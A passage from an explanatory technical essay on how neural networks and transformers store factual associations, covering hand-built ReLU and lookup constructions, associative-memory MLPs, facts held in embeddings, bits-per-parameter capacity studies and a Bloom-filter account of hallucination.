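The first neuron has weights 1, 0, 1 for the rows, 1, 0, 1 for the columns and a bias of −1. It outputs 1 only in the four corners, where both the row and the column have weight 1. The second neuron has row weights 1, 1, 0, column weights 0, 1, 0 and the same bias, so it outputs 1 only in the top two entries of the middle column. A single ReLU neuron could not have produced this table because the four entries at the bottom left are 0, 1 in the upper row and 1, 0 in the lower row. Two valid name pairs and their two mixtures form the same pattern, which one such neuron can't produce.

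The trained networks were messier in that their weights took arbitrary values, they subtracted tables as well as adding them, and they spread the storage over all the neurons. But each neuron is still tightly constrained, because about $2m$ numbers determine all $m^2$ entries of its table.

A network can be built by hand to store a random table with $m$ rows and $m$ columns. Each row gets its own neuron, which outputs 1 wherever that row contains a 1. This takes $m$ neurons with $2m$ input weights each, so each weight stores half a bit. A table with a thousand rows and columns would need 1,000 neurons built this way, while a trained network storing two bits per parameter would need about 250.

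### Which parts of a transformer store the labels

In 2026, two researchers studied a version of the task with many possible labels and only some of the pairs in use. They listed every possible pair of input tokens, shuffled the list, took as many pairs as they wanted to store and divided these evenly among the labels. They called each labelled pair a fact, and counted a network as having learned a set of facts if it gave the correct label the highest logit for every pair in the set.

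They made each part of a one-layer transformer optional, trained every combination of parts, and searched for the largest number of facts each version could learn. Adding an MLP layer increased that number by between 60% and 373%, more than any other part did. The 60% is probably too low, because the networks with an MLP in that comparison had learned all 1,024 facts available and might have learned more.

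Attention mattered little. It is needed here only to combine the two tokens, and the networks did as well or better when the researchers replaced it with a sum of two embeddings, one for each position. Attention with fixed, equal weights also beat attention with learned weights, even though learned weights can also be equal. Learned attention must therefore have been harder to train, so these counts measure how much the networks memorised in training, which can be less than they could hold.

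A reader of the work showed directly that training can fail to find weights that store more facts. One version of the network performed unusually badly, learning at most 504 facts. It normalised its vectors (rescaled them to a standard length) but had no biases and no connection that bypassed the MLP. The reader copied into it the weights of a network without normalisation that had learned 672 facts, and it then answered all 672 correctly. The copied weights still worked because normalisation here multiplies all the logits for an input by the same positive number, which doesn't change which label has the highest logit.

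As the network was scaled up, the number of facts it memorised grew roughly in proportion to its number of parameters. Doubling all the dimensions roughly quadrupled both. Counting bits predicts this, apart from a small correction because each label takes more bits to specify when there are more labels to choose from.

### Storing labels in silent neurons

The researchers then tried to write the weights themselves. They allowed formulas and step-by-step procedures, but not gradient descent or any other general-purpose optimiser. They reasoned that anyone who understands how a network stores facts should be able to store them without training.

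They kept only the two embeddings, one layer of ReLU neurons and the output weights. The network has fewer neurons than input tokens and usually fewer than labels. Each label gets several neurons, and labels share neurons, though no two have exactly the same set. Ideally, a label's neurons would be active only for that label's facts. This is usually impossible, for the same reason that one neuron can't separate two name pairs from their mixtures.

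The researchers designed the code so that all of a label's neurons are silent for its own facts. A ReLU turns every negative input into exactly 0, so silent neurons all have the same output. A weaker plan would make all of a label's neurons active for its own facts and accept that some other neurons will be active too. But neurons can be active to different degrees, so a wrong label with a few strongly active neurons could score higher than the right one.

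For each neuron, the procedure lists all the facts whose labels use that neuron and sets the input weights as follows:

1. Give a weight of −1 to the first tokens that occur most often in the list, and do the same for the second tokens.
2. If neither token of a listed fact has received −1, give both of them 0.
3. Give every remaining token +1.

A listed fact then contains either a −1, which the other token can at most cancel, or two zeros, so the neuron does not activate.

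Suppose the first token is A, B, C or D, the second is w, x, y or z, and the neuron must be silent for Aw, Ax, Bx and Cy. A and x each occur twice, so they get −1. Cy contains neither of them, so C and y get 0, and the other four tokens get +1. The neuron's outputs are then:

| | w (+1) | x (−1) | y (0) | z (+1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (−1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B (+1) | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| C (0) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
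| D (+1) | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The neuron is silent for all four required pairs, but also for Ay, Az, Cx and Dx.

Every label has the same negative output weight from each of its own neurons and zero weight from all others, so no logit can be above 0. The right label's logit is exactly 0 because none of its neurons are active. A wrong label's logit is negative if any of its neurons are active, but ties with the right label's if none are.

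More neurons per label make such ties less likely. The example neuron is silent for 4 of the 12 pairs where it doesn't have to be. If a wrong label had four neurons like this one, and their accidental silences were independent, all four would be silent in about 1 case in 81, compared with 1 in 3 for a single neuron. But with more neurons per label, each neuron serves more labels, so it must be silent for more facts and accidental silence becomes more common. The researchers therefore searched for the best number of neurons per label at every network size.

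### How close the hand-coded weights come

If the network is allowed to get up to 10% of the facts wrong, a trained network stores about 9.7 times as many facts as a hand-coded one of the same size. This gap stays roughly constant as the networks grow. If every fact must be right, the gap is larger (about 27-fold at one size) and widens with scale, which the researchers took as a sign of some flaw in the method.

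They also tested a hybrid with hand-written input weights and trained output weights. It stored about 3.5 times fewer facts than a fully trained network under both accuracy requirements. But it clearly beat a network with random input weights and trained output weights, so the hand-written input weights do help. Much of the fully hand-written network's remaining lost capacity comes from its crude output weights.

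A gap of this size isn't unusual. Hazy Research's *MLPs are Hebbian Memories* (2026) uses a different method on a related task, storing facts in an MLP by formula, and comes within a factor of 6 to 10 of training. But hand-coded weights may already have caught up on the original task. One of the two researchers later wrote that AI agents working on the challenge had found weights that seemed to match trained networks, or sometimes slightly beat them, though those results were still awaiting verification.

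Even if trained networks stored exactly as many facts as the hand-coded network, that would not show that they use the same method, and there are signs that they don't. When a network was trained on only as many facts as the hand-coded one could hold, its input weights formed three clusters, one near zero, one positive and one negative, much like the hand-coded −1, 0 and +1. At full capacity, though, the weights spread out and the clusters were hard to make out. The neurons differed from the hand-coded design more than the weights did, because trained networks appear to represent facts through patterns of active neurons, as the additive name-checking network does, while the hand-coded network uses patterns of inactive ones.

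### One neuron for every first token

The researchers showed that a network can store a label for every possible pair without error if it has one more neuron than there are possible first tokens.

Let $y(a,b)$, a number from 1 to $L$, be the correct label for the pair $(a,b)$. Each first token $a$ has its own neuron, neuron $a$. The token adds 0 to that neuron's input and a large negative number to the input of every other first token's neuron. The second token $b$ adds $y(i,b)$ to the input of each neuron $i$. Neuron $a$ therefore outputs $y(a,b)$, and the other first tokens' neurons output 0. The extra neuron always outputs 1.

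The output layer has to turn this number into a choice of label. One way is to give label $k$ a weight of $2k$ from every first-token neuron and $-k^2$ from the constant neuron. Its logit is then

$$z_k = 2k\,y - k^2 = y^2 - (k-y)^2,$$

which is highest when $k = y$. With three labels and $y = 2$, the logits are 3, 4 and 3.

This network is a lookup table written directly into the weights, with one weight for each entry. With 1,024 tokens in each position and 1,024 labels, it stores 10 bits for each of about a million pairs in about three million parameters, or 3.3 bits per parameter. The researchers think this design is probably close to the theoretical limit.

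They also think training is unlikely to produce this design. Only two neurons are active for any fact, the one for the first token and the constant one, whereas trained networks spread their activity over many neurons. The design also depends on precise values, as the subtractive name-checking network did. If the weight that stores label 20 has random noise of 10%, its error has a standard deviation of 2, and the network returns the right label only about one time in five. The design also needs a separate neuron for every first token. With fewer neurons, it can still store every pair whose first token has a neuron, but it cannot look up the others.

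### Pairs the network never stored

Boris the Brave's network trained on every cell of its table, so no pair was unfamiliar. The other networks stored only some of the possible pairs, and the researchers measured accuracy only on the stored ones. Given a pair it hasn't stored, such a network still assigns some label the highest logit. The training loss includes only the stored pairs, so training never corrects the answer to an unfamiliar one.

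The lookup-table network can reject unfamiliar pairs if it has an extra output for "not stored" and the builder leaves the weight at 0 for every pair without a label. Without the extra output, the first-token neuron outputs 0 for an unfamiliar pair, the logits are $-k^2$, and the network answers "label 1". The extra output is label 0, whose logit by the same formula is always 0. This is higher than every other logit for an unfamiliar pair and lower than the correct label's logit for a stored one, so the network rejects every unfamiliar pair and no stored ones. This works only because the builder set the blank entries to 0, which training on stored pairs alone would not encourage.

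The network with silent neurons could use a threshold instead. The highest logit is exactly 0 for every stored pair, so the network could reject any pair whose logits are all negative. It would wrongly accept an unfamiliar pair whenever all the neurons of some label happened to be silent. Accidental silence also causes its errors on stored pairs. If it gets 10% of those wrong, at least 10% must be affected, so it could easily accept a similar share of unfamiliar pairs. The researchers didn't test this.

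Trained networks don't have such a convenient threshold. In *Memorization in image classification*, Attri and Guth (2026) examined how trained networks respond to unfamiliar inputs, using images instead of token pairs. They trained networks on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, under three conditions. Twenty networks learned the true labels, twenty learned the same photographs with random labels, and twenty learned images made of random pixels. Within each condition, the networks differed only in their random starting weights.

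After each pass through the training images, Attri and Guth measured how uncertain each network was and how much the networks disagreed. Uncertainty is the entropy $H$ of a network's probabilities over the ten labels. Disagreement is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions:

$$D = H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m),$$

where $p_m$ is the prediction of network $m$ and $\bar p$ is the average over all $M$ networks. If one network is certain that an image shows a cat and another is certain that it shows a dog, each has an entropy of 0, but their average has an entropy of 1 bit, so $D$ is 1 bit. If both give cat and dog equal chances, $D$ is 0. The measure therefore distinguishes confident disagreement from uncertainty that the networks share.

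The networks trained on true labels disagreed little, even on new photographs. Those trained on random labels came to agree almost perfectly on the training images, but on new images they became more confident and disagreed more as training went on. Their accuracy on new images stayed near chance because the labels they had learned were arbitrary. The label predicted for any one new image depended on the starting weights, and over many starts each of the ten labels came up about equally often.

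*Neural Network Memorization Dissection* (2019) found that networks trained on true labels learned much the same thing regardless of their starting weights, size or architecture, while networks trained on random labels memorised them in many different ways.

The result has a limit, because a new photograph can resemble a stored one. The networks trained on random pixels disagreed on new images about as much as if each had picked a label at random. Those trained on photographs with random labels disagreed somewhat less, so something still influenced their answers in common. An unfamiliar pair of tokens can also resemble stored pairs, since both tokens may be familiar from other facts. Attri and Guth leave open whether their findings extend to facts in language models.

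The growing confidence matters most for recognition, because it means that a confident answer from one of these networks is not good evidence that the network has stored the input. The network may still be more confident on average about stored inputs. A confidence threshold would then identify some unfamiliar inputs, but training does not guarantee that it would cleanly separate them from stored ones.

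Agreement between separately trained networks would be a better signal. If five networks each chose one of ten labels independently and at random for an unfamiliar input, all five would agree only once in 10,000 cases. On a stored input, they would nearly always agree. But measuring agreement takes several networks, so a single network can't use it to decide whether to answer.

A single network can instead learn to reject, if its training includes unfamiliar pairs with "not stored" as the correct answer. This has a cost in storage. Take 100 possible first tokens and 100 second tokens, and suppose that 2,500 of the 10,000 pairs have one of 16 labels. The labels take 4 bits each, or 10,000 bits in total. A network that must also reject the other 7,500 pairs without error has to store which 2,500 pairs are valid, and this takes

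$$\log_2\binom{10{,}000}{2{,}500} \approx 8{,}100 \text{ bits}$$

more. If the network stored two bits per parameter, it would need about 9,000 parameters instead of 5,000.

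## Facts as associations in weights and embeddings

A transformer represents the subject of a question and its possible answers as vectors, and it usually has many more of these vectors than dimensions. Storing a fact means mapping the subject's vector to the answer's vector. The simplest way to do this is with a linear associative memory, a single matrix that multiplies the vector for an input (the key) and returns the vector for its answer (the value).

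### Many facts in one matrix

To link a key $k$ to a value $v$, the builder adds the matrix $v k^\top$, whose entry in row $a$ and column $b$ is $v_a k_b$. If the key has length 1, multiplying this matrix by $k$ returns $v$. Researchers call such memories Hebbian, after the psychologist Donald Hebb, because each weight grows with the product of the activity at its two ends. For $N$ pairs, the builder adds up $N$ such matrices:

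$$W = \sum_{i=1}^{N} v_i k_i^\top, \qquad W k_j = v_j + \sum_{i \ne j} (k_i \cdot k_j)\, v_i .$$

The output is the right value plus interference from every other pair. Perpendicular keys would remove the interference, but only $d$ keys can be mutually perpendicular in $d$ dimensions. Random keys are nearly perpendicular, so the matrix can hold far more pairs, though each adds a small error.

The memory only has to return a vector whose dot product with $v_j$ is higher than its dot product with any other value, so it doesn't have to reproduce $v_j$ exactly. A transformer's final matrix picks the next token in the same way.

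Suppose 10,000 key-value pairs are stored in 1,000 dimensions, and every key and value is a different random unit vector. The dot product of two such vectors has a standard deviation of about 0.032. Each of the other 9,999 pairs adds the product of two of these dot products, typically about 0.001, to the right value's score. These contributions have random signs, so together they come to about $\sqrt{10{,}000} \times 0.001 = 0.1$. The right value therefore scores 1, give or take 0.1. A wrong value scores 0, give or take 0.11, and the best of the 9,999 wrong values usually reaches about 0.42, so the right value almost always scores highest.

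The correct value still scores highest, even though the interference vector has a length of about 3.2 and the answer vector has a length of 1. The interference points in an essentially random direction, so very little of it lies along any one value.

An unknown key has no right value, so its output is all interference and its best score stays near 0.40. The top score can therefore serve as a recognition signal. With a threshold of 0.6, the memory would wrongly reject fewer than one in 10,000 stored keys and wrongly accept fewer than one in 10,000 unknown ones. The same calculation for heavier loads gives:

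| Pairs stored | Right value's score | Best wrong value | Recall errors | Best value for an unknown key | Recognition errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 ± 0.10 | 0.42 | almost none | 0.40 | under 0.01% |
| 20,000 | 1 ± 0.14 | 0.60 | about 1% | 0.58 | 1–2% |
| 50,000 | 1 ± 0.22 | 0.97 | about 44% | 0.96 | about 30% |

The last column uses the threshold at which false acceptances and false rejections are equally common. Recall and recognition fail at about the same load because the same interference causes both. The table covers only unknown keys that are unrelated to every stored key. An unknown key that closely resembles a stored one would retrieve much of the stored key's value and could pass the threshold even in a lightly loaded memory.

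### How storage grows with the number of weights

The interference has a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{N}/d$, so the number of pairs the matrix can hold grows roughly with its number of weights, $d^2$. Nichani, Lee and Bietti proved this up to logarithmic factors in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (2024). If the keys and values are independent random unit vectors and no two keys share a value, the matrix above recalls all $N$ pairs with high probability once $d^2$ exceeds $N$ times some power of $\log N$.

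The condition that no two keys share a value greatly affects capacity. In the example, the small overlap between keys and the small overlap between values both weaken the interference from each other pair. If two keys share a value, only the overlap between the keys weakens it. Suppose 1,500 athletes are split equally among three sports, again in 1,000 dimensions. The right sport scores 1, give or take 0.71, and each wrong sport scores 0, give or take 0.71, so the matrix gets about a quarter of the athletes wrong. The same million weights could hold 20,000 pairs with separate values at an error rate of 1%. Nichani and colleagues note that without this condition, a linear memory's capacity may be as low as $d$.

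An MLP can do better because it has a non-linearity between the keys and the values. Each row of $W_{\text{up}}$ acts as a key, and the matching column of $W_{\text{down}}$ acts as a value. The Michael Jordan neuron described earlier is the simplest case. Giving each fact its own neuron would leave little interference, but in 1,000 dimensions each fact would take 2,000 weights.

In a more economical design, every neuron helps to store every fact. Nichani and colleagues give the neurons random input weights. Each fact then adds its value to the output weights of every neuron, scaled by a function of how strongly the fact's key drives that neuron. With enough neurons, the network approximates

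$$F(x) \approx \sum_i (k_i \cdot x)^p\, v_i .$$

An exact match still counts in full, because $1^p = 1$, but an overlap of 0.03 shrinks to about 0.001 when $p = 2$. With exact squares, the interference among 10,000 pairs in the earlier example would fall from 0.1 to about 0.005. But approximating such powers accurately takes many neurons, so storage again grows in proportion to the number of weights. An MLP with $m$ neurons can hold $N$ associations once $md$ exceeds $N$ times a power of $\log N$.

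They then extended the result to a one-layer transformer whose input contains a subject and a relation, such as a country and "capital", among irrelevant tokens. The proof assumes that different relations never share an answer, and that the attention heads have enough dimensions to pick out the subject and the relation. Under these and some further conditions, the transformer can answer every question if either its attention weights or its MLP weights are numerous enough to hold the facts. One of the further conditions is that the MLP has roughly as many neurons as there are facts with the most common answer. Since either part could hold the facts, the theorem doesn't show which part does so in a trained transformer.

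The phrase "up to logarithmic factors" covers a large gap. *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* (Dugan, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) reports that the proof for MLPs allows for $\log^{11} N$ times more parameters than the theoretical minimum. Taken literally, with natural logarithms, that factor exceeds a trillion for a million facts. The memories that Nichani and colleagues trained needed far fewer parameters than the proof allows, with counts that grew only as $N \log N$.

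### Writing an MLP's weights directly

By the same bit-counting argument as before, a network with a fixed number of bits per weight needs at least about $F \log V$ weights to be able to map each of $F$ keys to any of $V$ values. Two research groups with some members in common set out to build MLPs that reach this limit without the extra logarithms.

The December 2025 construction, by Dugan and colleagues, first compresses the answers:

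1. Give each value a short code by multiplying a vector for that value by a random matrix. If the values are well separated, the code needs only on the order of $\log V$ numbers.
2. For each number in the code, build a group of neurons that outputs exactly the right number for every key.
3. Multiply the code by the random matrix again to turn it back into a full-length vector, which scores highest with the right value.

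The neurons in the second step are gated, as in many current language models. A gated neuron computes two weighted sums of its input, passes one through an activation function and multiplies the results: $\sigma(g \cdot x)\,(a \cdot x)$. The builder picks the weights $g$ at random and leaves them fixed. The output then depends linearly on the remaining weights $a$, so the builder can find them by solving a system of linear equations, one for each key. For 10,000 keys in 1,000 dimensions, ten neurons per code number provide enough unknowns.

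For the vector in the first step, the builder computes the best output for each value, which is not always the value itself. Suppose the output should select the value (1, 0) over another value, (2, 0). An output of (1, 0) scores 1 with the first value and 2 with the second, so it selects the wrong one. An output of (−1, 0) scores −1 and −2, so it selects the first. Dugan and colleagues use the term decodability for a measure of how well even the best outputs separate the values. It predicted the size of MLP needed to store a set of facts very closely ($R^2$ above 0.97), for both constructed and trained MLPs.

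They proved that this design needs on the order of $F \log V$ weights when decodability doesn't shrink as the set grows. It works for almost any set of keys, whereas the earlier theorem required keys spread evenly in all directions. In experiments, MLPs built this way needed 5 to 150 times fewer parameters than the earlier construction, but about 20 times more than trained MLPs. Fitting the codes and neurons by gradient descent, while keeping the overall design, narrowed the gap with ordinary training to about fourfold.

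The July 2026 construction, by Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, returns to the sum that defined the linear memory. Each neuron multiplies two random weighted sums of the input, and the output matrix stores the values against the resulting patterns of activity:

$$\phi(x) = (Ax) \odot (Gx), \qquad B = \sum_i v_i\, \phi(k_i)^\top, \qquad \mathrm{MLP}(x) = B\,\phi(x).$$

Here $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry. With suitable scaling, $\phi(k) \cdot \phi(x)$ is on average $(k \cdot x)^2$, so this network also squares the overlaps, and building it doesn't require solving any equations.

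The proof concerns the margin, the gap between the right value's score and the best wrong score. For keys and values spread evenly in all directions, the smallest margin over all $F$ facts is at least

$$1 - C\sqrt{\frac{F \log F}{md}},$$

where $C$ is a constant. The 1 comes from the stored fact and the rest is interference. The margin stays positive as long as $md$ grows in proportion to $F \log F$, so the construction reaches the theoretical minimum number of weights. Counted in bits, it needs another logarithmic factor, because the weights need some precision. The most efficient version, which comes within the factor of 6 to 10 of training mentioned earlier, replaces the random matrices with ones fitted to the keys and values by least squares.

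Garcia and colleagues also prove that any MLP is exactly equivalent to a Hebbian memory of its own inputs and outputs, once a correction removes the correlations between its neurons. This doesn't show that training stores facts by adding them up one at a time, because the proof takes whatever the MLP outputs as the values to store. It therefore also applies to a network with random weights that has learned no facts. As with the hand-coded weights for random labels, a construction with the right capacity may work differently from a trained network.

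### Making the stored facts usable

Inside a transformer, an MLP rarely receives an exact key, because attention has to find the subject among other tokens and mixes some of their vectors into the result. Two studies tested this by freezing a fact-storing MLP inside a one-layer transformer and training attention to use it. Each input was a sequence of junk symbols containing one key, after which the transformer had to output the matching value.

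A transformer can fail to recall facts that its MLP stores. Garcia and colleagues put 2,048 facts into MLPs of increasing width. An MLP by itself can recall every fact once its smallest margin is above zero, but the transformer's accuracy lagged until the margin was well above zero. The errors in attention's output also grew with the amount of junk in the input, so longer inputs need larger margins.

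This creates a trade-off between storing more facts and keeping them usable. Dugan and colleagues raised an MLP's capacity by rescaling the embeddings so that they spread more evenly in all directions. But the resulting MLPs were more sensitive to small changes in their input, and the transformer could retrieve a smaller share of the facts they stored.

The transformer itself also needed changes. Dugan and colleagues made four:

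- The transformer and the MLP used the same embeddings.
- The residual connections, which normally carry a vector around each layer, were absent.
- The normalisation before the MLP stayed fixed during training.
- Attention could choose which token vectors to blend but could not transform them, because the matrices that would do so stayed fixed at the identity.

Garcia and colleagues explain that removing the residual connection after attention and fixing those matrices made it harder for the transformer to memorise facts outside the MLP. Their results suggest this precaution was necessary. When they counted any correct answer about the training facts, transformers stored roughly two to eight times as many facts for a given number of parameters as when the transformers also had to work with a replacement MLP. This is probably because attention had stored some of the facts.

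Handling sentences required more changes. For a task about books and their authors, the researchers treated each title and each author's name as a single token. They also gave the transformer a small separate component for ordinary wording and let the transformer adjust how much it used this component and the MLP that stored the facts. An MLP trained only to rank the right author first was perfectly accurate by itself but only about 90% accurate inside the transformer. Training the MLP to reproduce each author's full vector raised the transformer's accuracy to 99.8%.

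### Storing the answers in the subject's embedding

All these constructions treat embeddings as fixed labels that carry no facts. In an ordinary language model, training also adjusts the embeddings, so they can store information. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues worked out what this makes possible in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026).

Suppose there are $N$ subjects and $R$ relations, such as birthplace, occupation and language. In one construction, each subject's embedding consists of $R$ blocks, and each block holds a code for one answer. Michael Jordan's embedding would have one block for his sport and another for his birthplace. The relation in the question determines which block passes through the MLP. With ReLU neurons, for example, the relation can push the inputs to neurons that read the other blocks below zero. The MLP then works as a selector, so its weights need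 to store only the location of each kind of answer, not the answers for individual subjects.

A one-layer transformer can provably recall all $NR$ facts in this way with embeddings of about $6R\log N$ dimensions and an MLP whose width also grows only as $R \log N$. The storage limits still apply, because the table of $N$ subject embeddings grows with the number of facts. The total number of parameters is similar to that of the earlier constructions, but most of the storage is in this table, from which the network reads only the rows it needs, whereas an ordinary MLP uses every weight in every computation.

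To see whether training finds this solution, Ravfogel and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on random facts about 4,096 subjects. With 16 relations, 128 dimensions were enough to learn all 65,536 facts. When the subject embeddings stayed at their random starting values, the network needed 512 dimensions. Counting bits also suggests that the embeddings held many of the facts. The random facts take about 692,000 bits to specify, and the MLP in the 128-dimensional network has about 131,000 weights. Storing all the facts in the MLP would take more than five bits per weight, well above the two bits per weight that Boris the Brave's trained networks reached.

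The required dimension also grew as each account predicts. With trainable embeddings, it grew logarithmically with the number of subjects. With frozen embeddings and a fixed number of neurons, it grew roughly in proportion to the number of subjects, because widening the vectors was the only way to add weights to the network.

A separate linear map for each relation could read the answer from a subject's trained embedding almost perfectly, even for subjects not used to fit the map. When the researchers changed an embedding just enough to replace one answer, the network gave the new answer for that relation and mostly kept its answers for the others. This shows that the network uses the information in the embedding.

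The errors of networks that were too small also fit this account. With 48 dimensions, a network got 59% of the facts right, and 84% of its errors were correct answers to a different question about the same subject, like giving Michael Jordan's birthplace when asked for his sport. These made up 39% of the errors in a frozen-embedding network of similar accuracy, compared with about 0.4% if wrong answers were random. The trained embeddings retrieved the right subject's answers, but the MLP could not separate them cleanly.

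A network that stores facts in embeddings can only look up a subject's embedding if the subject appears in the text. A question about the mother of Michael Jordan's wife names him but not his wife, so the network can look up his embedding but not hers. To answer in one step, his embedding would also have to contain facts about her, and the number of such facts grows exponentially with the length of the chain of relations. If the network writes out the wife's name first, it can then look up her embedding. Ravfogel and colleagues found that transformers trained to write these intermediate names were nearly perfect on chains of four relations, while accuracy fell sharply without them.

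### Swapping the MLP or resetting the embeddings

Both accounts have passed a test in which researchers replace the part that is thought to hold the facts and keep the rest. Dugan and colleagues took their trained book-and-author transformer and inserted an MLP that paired the books with different authors. Without further training, the transformer named the new authors with over 99% accuracy, and its prediction error on the other words rose by only about 3%. These MLPs were trained by gradient descent.

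Garcia and colleagues used the same method to edit facts. They assigned new authors to 1,638 of 16,384 books, trained a new MLP on the complete revised list and swapped it into the transformer. The transformer then gave the new author for 99.8% of the changed books and the original author for 99.9% of the others. AlphaEdit, the best of three existing methods that adjust a model's weights in place, scored 48% and 77%. The comparison favoured the swap, because the new MLP was fitted to a complete list of facts, and no such list exists for a pretrained language model. The method also worked with a constructed MLP, but that MLP needed twice as many neurons.

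Ravfogel and colleagues kept the trained MLP, created a new set of random facts and calculated subject embeddings that would encode the new answers in the same format as the old ones. The MLP then recalled the new facts with what they describe as substantial accuracy, although it had never trained on them. An MLP that stored the old facts as keys and values should have performed at chance on the new ones.

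The MLP swap shows that attention can learn a general way to query a memory without learning what the memory contains. It also shows that the facts in that transformer were in the MLP, but the transformer was designed to store them there, with frozen embeddings and restricted attention. The embedding reset comes closer to showing where training puts facts when the design doesn't fix their location, since the embeddings, attention and MLP could all change. In the control networks with frozen embeddings, the same reset gave accuracy near chance. Retraining only the subject embeddings of those control networks could still restore high accuracy on new facts. Embeddings can therefore store new facts even when the original ones were stored elsewhere, so successful retraining would not have shown where the network first stored its facts.

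The two results are compatible because different parts of the networks were trained in each case. Neither shows how a full language model distributes facts across its parts. The input embeddings alone are unlikely to hold most of them. GPT-3's embedding table covers about 50,000 tokens and contains roughly 0.6 billion numbers, about 0.5% as many as its MLP layers. Many names, such as Michael Jordan, also span several tokens, so no single row of the table represents them.

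A deeper network could combine the two methods. Early MLP layers could look up facts about Michael Jordan and add them to the vector at his last name, and later layers could select the fact needed to answer the question. Ravfogel and colleagues suggest that the structure they found may emerge in the middle layers of real models. Their probes of five pretrained models are consistent with that idea, but they did not intervene on those models to test it.

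Where a network stores its facts also affects how it might recognise an unknown subject. A key-value MLP compares the input with what it has stored, so a low top score can mean that nothing matched. A selector passes on the chosen part of the embedding without making this comparison. If training never adjusted a subject's embedding, that part would probably match no answer well, and the top score might again be low. These experiments measured recall only for stored facts, so they don't show whether either signal would work in a trained network.

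## Storage limits and false recognition

In the earlier sections, counting bits gave a lower limit on the size of several small networks. The same method applies to language models if researchers know exactly how much information the training text contains. The results matter for recognition as well as recall, because a network also needs memory to tell stored facts from similar false claims.

### Measuring bits per parameter

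Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented up to 20 million people. Each had a random name, gender, birth date, birth city, university, field of study and employer, and a program turned these into short English biographies with varied wording. Specifying one person's attributes takes 47.6 bits. The names come from a pool of 160 million, so a model that has memorised a million of them has narrowed the pool by a factor of 160, which adds 7.3 bits per person. The facts about a million people therefore amount to about 55 million bits.

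Models rarely learn a fact perfectly or not at all, so the measure gives partial credit. A birth city is one of 200, which makes it worth 7.6 bits. A model that gives the right city a probability of 1/4 is still 2 bits short, so it has learned 5.6 of them. Words that carry no fact, such as "was born in", don't count. For $N$ people and $P$ parameters, the number of bits per parameter is

$$R = \frac{N \log_2 (N_0/e^{p_1}) + N \log_2 (S_0/e^{p_2})}{P},$$

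where $N_0$ is the number of possible names, $S_0$ is the number of possible sets of attributes, and $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the model's average losses on a whole name and a whole set of attributes.

Allen-Zhu and Li trained models based on GPT-2, with between 1 million and 500 million parameters. When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, the best models stored at least 2 bits per parameter, and none stored more than 2.3. Boris the Brave's much smaller networks also stored random tables at 2 bits per parameter. Models that needed to store no more than 1.8 bits per parameter learned their facts almost perfectly.

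Models store two bits per parameter only under favourable conditions. With 100 appearances per fact instead of 1,000, the best rate fell to about 1 bit per parameter. When seven eighths of the training text was junk, models stored about 20 times less of the useful material at 100 appearances. Starting every useful passage with a special marker, similar to a website's name, reduced that loss to a factor of two. Rounding the trained weights to 8 bits did not lower the rate, but rounding them to 4 bits cut it to 0.7 bits per parameter. Removing every MLP layer made no difference after 1,000 appearances, which shows that attention can store facts too, but it reduced storage by a factor of more than 1.5 after 100 appearances.

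Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, found a higher figure. They trained models on random token sequences, which contain no pattern to learn, and measured how many bits the models' predictions saved in encoding the sequences. The 2026 conference version, *How much can language models memorize?*, puts the capacity of GPT-style models at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling weight precision from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

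The two estimates differ partly because they measure different abilities. A model in the random-sequence test only has to continue a string it has seen. Allen-Zhu and Li's models had to link a name to the right attribute across many wordings, and after some further training they could answer questions about that attribute. They also had to learn the sentences around the facts, which takes capacity that their estimate doesn't count. Both figures describe what training achieved, so a better training method could exceed them. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) combines them into a range of 2 to 4 bits per parameter.

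Measured storage also depends on the counting method, as *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) illustrates. A LoRA adapter is a small set of extra weights that training adjusts while the original model stays frozen. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model from Alibaba, an adapter stored at least 2.00 bits per parameter. On the smaller Qwen2.5-0.5B, measured storage was zero for the largest dataset, even though training had reduced the number of bits needed to encode unseen random sequences from 1,068 to about 840. The measure counts a training sequence only once it can be encoded in fewer than 704 bits, and no sequence reached that threshold in the time allowed.

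### Accepting some false claims to save memory

In the earlier example, rejecting unused pairs without error took about 3.2 bits per stored pair, and this number rises with the number of possible inputs. Storing exactly which $n$ of $u$ possible items are on a list takes about $\log_2(u/n) + 1.44$ bits per listed item when $n$ is much smaller than $u$. For 15,145 random strings of 15 letters, that is about 58 bits per string.

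A Bloom filter, which the computer scientist Burton Bloom described in 1970, needs much less storage because it tolerates mistakes. It is a long row of bits that all start at 0. To store "Peyton Manning", a program runs the name through several hash functions, fixed formulas that each turn a name into an apparently random position in the row. It then sets the bits at those positions to 1. To check a name, the program computes that name's positions in the same way and accepts the name only if they all hold a 1.

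A Bloom filter never rejects a stored name, because nothing sets a bit back to 0. It accepts an unknown name if other names have set all of that name's bits. With 10 bits per stored name and seven hash functions, about half the bits end up as 1, so an unknown name passes about 0.8% of the time ($0.5^7$). At that size, a million names fit into 1.25 megabytes, however long they are. The filter can recognise a name it is given, but the stored names can't be read back out of it.

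Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, analyse a language model as if it were a filter of this kind for factual claims. Their argument rests on four premises:

- The facts are random. Every set of $n$ claims from a universe of $u$ plausible ones is equally likely to be the set of facts, so no rule helps to identify them.
- The world is closed. Training covers every fact, and all other claims count as false.
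- Facts are rare, which means that $n$ is a tiny fraction of $u$.
- Memory is limited. The weights hold only so many bits of information about which claims are facts.

The closed world makes the model's task easier than it is in reality because the training text contains every fact the model needs. Any errors must therefore have a cause other than facts missing from the training text.

The model gives each claim a score between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to be a fact. Let $P$ be the distribution of scores among facts and $Q$ the distribution among non-facts. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far $P$ departs from $Q$:

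$$D(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_x P(x) \log_2 \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}.$$

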